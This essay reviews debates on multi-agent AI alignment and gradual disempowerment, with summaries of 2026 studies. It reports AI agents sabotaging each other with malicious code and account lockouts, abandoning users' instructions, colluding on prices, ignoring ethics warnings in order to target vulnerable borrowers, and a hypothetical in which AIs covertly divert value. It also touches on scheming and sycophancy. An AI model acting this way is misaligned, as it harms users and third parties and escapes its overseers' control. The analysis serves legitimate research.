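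Postponement also assumes that people will keep the power to respond while they wait. That assumption is reasonable if AIs become good advisers before companies and states stop depending on human work. If AIs become good advisers only afterward, people will have lost part of their bargaining power by the time they get the advice. Some measures, such as giving citizens a legal claim on AI profits, are easier to pass while workers can still strike.

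### Do aligned agents make an aligned group?

The skeptics' argument implies that good behavior in single systems should mostly carry over to groups of them. Großmann disagrees, arguing that "alignment does not compose" and that developers therefore have to establish it again at each level, from the agent to the team to the society around it. Großmann cites several experiments but concedes that none shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

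In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases in which US agencies had penalized companies, and two were software projects. In each, the more profitable answer was the more harmful one. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. In one example, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and refinancing their loans automatically, and scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

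Refusals explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the consulting tasks, and human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also found the teams' work less ethical. Two patterns in the transcripts may explain why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider the whole plan. When other agents emailed ethical concerns to their teammates, the teammates ignored the emails and then stopped writing to them.

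A better model, Opus 4.5, removed much of the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a sepsis treatment task, but it stayed at 0.142 in a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues also found few gaps with OpenAI's models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. The result is encouraging for the skeptics, but it doesn't show the reliable transfer that their argument depends on.

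"Ethics" in this study mostly means following Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The teams arguably did better by the standard of single-system alignment, since they gave their clients more of what they had asked for, but borrowers suffered. This is closer to what Edelman and colleagues warn about, AI that serves an organization at everyone else's expense, than to an outcome in which the owners lose too.

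Großmann also quotes Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026): "Coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence nor alignment at the individual level." The paper's experiments are more mixed than the quotation suggests. In one, researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, but didn't tell them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They killed each other's processes, locked accounts and disguised malicious code. Across 120 runs per model, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

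The sabotage is a weak example of aligned agents failing as a group, because few users who ask for a rewrite would approve of malware. It looks more like the ordinary misalignment that Kosoy saw in Critch's story. The truces support her suggestion that capable agents can work out how to cooperate on their own, but some were bad for users. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions.

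A pricing game comes closer to what Critch had in mind. Between three and eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. Each agent served its own seller, but their combined behavior hurt the buyers. In 2021, Christiano had asked Critch for a concrete case in which the productive parts of rival economies cooperate so well that they overwhelm the societies they belong to. The pricing game shows only part of this, because the agents cooperate but the profits still go to their owners.

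Anthropic also tested groups of agents with no conflict of interest. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as job candidates. Each had some facts that the others lacked, and the facts all four had pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right in about 85% of 400 runs, and groups of the other models in only 17% to 36%. The agents had no reason to deceive each other, so their failures came from how they shared and weighed information. Better models may fix that, but until they do, a government could consult several honest AI advisers and still miss a warning that only one of them could give.

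## The complaint that the wider problem is too vague to work on

The workability complaint is that someone can accept that groups of well-behaved AIs sometimes fail and still have no idea how to study the problem. It applies to some proposals for the wider system more than others. One way to judge a proposal is to ask what a researcher would do and what result would show that the work had failed.

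### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit compares hierarchical agency to the study of conflict before game theory. People knew a good deal about cooperation and betrayal from war, gambling and board games, but he suspects that few of them expected mathematics to help. He wants a similarly simple theory of how a whole agent relates to its parts, with three properties:

1. Wholes and parts are the same type of object. If workers are agents who vote, and their vote produces a contract, the theory fails, because a contract is not an agent.
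2. The theory can describe real situations, such as a company that gains power at its employees' expense or holds different beliefs from them.
3. Its objects have something like beliefs and goals.

These requirements are specific enough to rule out some candidate theories. Kulveit thinks Cartesian Frames, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical account of agents, falls short on the third because it suits actions better than goals. He is more hopeful about active inference, a theory that describes both perception and action in terms of beliefs. Ideally, he would like to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts.

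A researcher would therefore look for mathematics with these three properties and reject any candidate that lacked one. But a theory could have all three and still not help anyone train a model or run a government ministry. One commenter on Kulveit's post noted that economists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of their subjects but use a mixture of tools to understand the whole, and worried that alignment researchers rely too much on formal methods.

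Kulveit replied that an exact definition should hold up better than a verbal one as AI becomes more capable. For example, a developer could train a model with an instruction to find what it reads less surprising, or with a formula that measures surprise. The instruction depends on what the model takes "surprising" to mean, and he expects heavy training to change that meaning in strange ways. The theory therefore has a practical use in specifying how an AI's values may change. But this use applies to the competing goals within one AI, which Kulveit treats as smaller agents, so success would mainly help single-system alignment.

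The same commenter asked whether the key question was still the alignment of the agent at the top. Kulveit answered that the top agent need not be the strongest, citing a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which has only a little agency. That is a fair answer for a group like this, but the question remains for an AI that supervises thousands of others. Another commenter challenged the first requirement, arguing that small and large scales can behave very differently in physics, so there may be no single theory that fits both a company and its staff.

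Vanessa Kosoy had doubts about the hierarchical frame, but she sketched a small piece of the mathematics and called her sketch extremely simplistic. In her model, a decision shows intent if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice available. The same definition applies to a group, with its members' decisions counted together as one.

Suppose two players each choose heads, tails or a coin flip, and both decide to flip. Each player's decision can show intent, because flipping is the best choice for a player who wants the two results to differ and believes the other will somehow match any definite choice. But the joint decision shows no intent by the pair, because a pair with shared goals could always do at least as well by choosing the best of the four possible results outright. Two coin flips produce each result a quarter of the time, so their value is the average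 of the four.

Kosoy's definition treats wholes and parts alike, as Kulveit wants, but it does not yet distinguish a company from a crowd. Two strangers who both happen to choose heads would count as having a collective intent, because a single agent who wanted two heads would have made the same choices. Kosoy thinks a full theory would first need a better theory of single agents. This supports the skeptics' case for studying single agents first, though she allows that starting with collectives might help.

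### A story with every step filled in

Gradual disempowerment is a prediction, so researchers can check whether it is coming true, but critics complain that it includes too few intermediate steps to check.

One commenter on the paper's LessWrong post asked for "a simple caricature scenario where each step feels plausible". The story would have to end with AIs colonizing space in pursuit of goals that no person endorses while the remaining people starve, not with shareholders or dictators in charge. The commenter couldn't work out how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, or why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods.

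The commenter also listed three features of today's world that make the outcome less likely, including that there is no hot global war and that AIs have no rights. Losing any of these features would be dangerous in many other scenarios too, so the commenter suggested protecting them directly instead of attempting something more "systemic". A co-author of the paper replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of these protections failed completely, and expected the lack of AI rights to weaken first. Researchers can at least watch for that, for example by tracking laws that let AIs own property.

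In the same discussion, an author imagined a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some people want its written principles to favor world peace and others the national interest, so it gets a muddled mixture of both. Factions compete to edit the principles, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently left out. This scenario is much more concrete, but it doesn't meet the commenter's request, because the people who run that power structure may still be in charge.

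Tom Davidson, who had also asked for specific cases and estimates, tried to write such a story himself. He wrote one version in which companies stop offering truthful AI and another in which the AIs are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power.

The scenario begins with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of other firms that adapt their models for customers. The AIs pursue their own goals when they can get away with it. Companies that tolerate this gain an advantage, and people adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as that AIs deserve rights or that there is no need to care what happens in 20 years. People who object start fewer AI companies, and some who do take part change their beliefs to feel better about it. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete must use superintelligent AIs that divert more than 99% of the value they create to their own purposes.

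Davidson then objected that if the AIs don't seek power, people could set millions of them to work on alignment, so the threat may depend on alignment getting harder as AI becomes more capable. He also noted that cultures often change radically because older generations die, which he didn't expect to happen here. He found the threat coherent but thought changes this large were unlikely.

Another problem with the final step is that competition should favor AIs that divert less of the value. A company whose AIs diverted 90% would keep ten times as much as a rival whose AIs diverted 99%, unless its own AIs were also about ten times less productive. Readers can make this kind of objection only because Davidson spelled out the steps.

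Jedlička would fill in the scenarios with social science instead. He argues that people act on what they expect, so customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity". He cites the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, and organized opponents who have lost their work. He also expects countries to diverge, and suggests the European Union's stronger social protections may help it absorb job losses.

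This would give researchers more to observe, including strikes, new laws and differences between countries. But a forecast in which society may resist, split or reverse course fits almost any outcome, so it would be harder to prove wrong. Resistance also doesn't guarantee a different ending. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to weaken too. A better scenario would therefore need to cover when people resist as well as whether they do. Davidson's request for estimates and Jedlička's social theory would both help with that.

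### Thick models of value

Full-stack alignment has the most detailed research plan. Edelman and colleagues argue that the two usual ways of representing what people want both lose important information. A record of preferences shows that someone kept scrolling, but not whether the reason was interest or addiction. Written principles such as "be helpful" don't specify what helpfulness means when a student asks an AI for the answers to a take-home exam.

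A thick model of value sets rules for what can count as a value, and it can record why someone holds that value and how it relates to other values. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences but not what they say. One possible rule would include only things that people consider part of living well, and exclude things they want purely as a means, such as wealth.

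They describe five areas where such models could help and pose open research questions for each. They rarely say what would count as failure, so the last column of this table suggests one possible sign of failure.

| Area | What researchers would build | A possible sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal assistants | An assistant that finds out what a user values about "healthy living" before making plans | Users later reject the values it attributed to them |
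| Social norms | A moderator that recognizes when a minority is reclaiming a slur | It bans the same people as a simple word filter |
| Negotiation | AI agents that make commitments based on values | Ruthless agents profit by faking commitments |
| The economy | An intermediary that pays suppliers according to how much customers' lives improve | Suppliers raise the score without helping customers |
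| Regulation | AI representatives that negotiate for citizens at machine speed | Citizens reject the agreements |

Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Their best example of a tested method is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response to a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. One participant might begin with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and, on reflection, care most about whether the girl can talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation, and the method combines their judgments into a graph that shows which values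 they consider wisest.

In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value did not win. The survey could have gone badly, so it was a real test of whether people accepted the procedure. But the method stops before anyone uses the winning values to choose a chatbot's answers. It also relies on an AI interviewer, and Edelman and colleagues say that how to tell genuine moral assistance from subtle manipulation is an open question. People might also rate the process as fair if the interviewer had steered everyone toward agreeable answers.

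### Is single-system work better defined?

The complaint assumes that researchers who study one AI at a time have clearer goals, and some of them certainly do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures and had AI agents work on them. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards.

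For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model for about 30 minutes at a time and built on one another's results. A method scored zero if it failed to improve results on any one of the three to five safety tests, and the evaluators rejected it if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

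Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. The comparison favored the agents, since the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, a problem is well defined if agents can make this much progress on it in a working day.

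Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure. When a failure is new or rare and has no benchmark, the agents have no target. The ten failures include social bias, which can harm people who never use the system. All ten were workable because someone had built tests for them. Sycophancy, too, was a vague idea before researchers built tests for it.

Choosing what to study is much harder. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Their examples are about single-system problems, such as measuring a model's resistance to malicious instructions hidden in its data. At first, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, overall agreement was 49%. It rose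 to 68% only for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion.

Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these clear-cut judgments 77% of the time, while the best AI model agreed 60% of the time. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. More time might raise agreement, especially since some researchers had misread a proposal.

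These results give some support to Yudkowsky's doubt, in point 38 of *AGI Ruin*, that the field could recognize progress. If experts can't agree on which proposals are promising, they may also struggle to direct money and people toward the right ones. But Chen's tests show that researchers can recognize some kinds of success once they have results. Yudkowsky would probably reply that those aren't the successes that matter. If so, he has the same complaint about most single-system research that other skeptics have about ecosystem-level work.

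Even the goal of single-system research is less clear than it sounds. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, find three goals behind the word "alignment". Some researchers want AI to do its tasks reliably, some want it not to worsen social problems, and others want to prevent it from taking over. These goals can conflict. Reducing a model's factual mistakes makes it more useful, but may also make it better at scheming if it is secretly misaligned.

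Jha and colleagues classify preventing gradual disempowerment as a policy ideal and say researchers should distinguish such ideals from the properties they want a model to have. A researcher with this ideal might train models to contradict users who hold false beliefs, to help people see the world more accurately. Another with the same ideal might object that this gives AI developers too much power over users. The skeptics are right that the ideal alone doesn't tell either researcher what to build, but the ideal of preventing a takeover doesn't tell researchers what to build either. Jha and colleagues point out that researchers have no generally superhuman AI to test, so they study stand-ins, such as the apparent preferences of today's models. Bensinger's warning about loose uses of "alignment" therefore applies to both sides.

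### Measuring disempowerment

Ecosystem-level researchers have begun to take their own measurements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people use chatbots, is the largest such effort besides the experiments with teams of AI agents. It analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai with a tool that protects users' privacy. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

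They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

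A transcript usually can't show what a person really values or what they did afterward, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. The most common severe form, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The researchers also found signs of actual harm, including users who regretted sending messages the AI had drafted and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

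In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, which is evidence for one step in Davidson's stories, that customers prefer AIs that flatter them. But a rating records how someone felt at the time, and they might prefer a more honest AI after seeing the consequences.

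The study's measurement is also far from the original prediction. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AIs outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. They did not test this, and they describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They also deliberately left out of their definition whether the world suits a person's values, so someone who had lost their job and political influence to AI would still count as empowered if they understood what had happened and acted on their own values.
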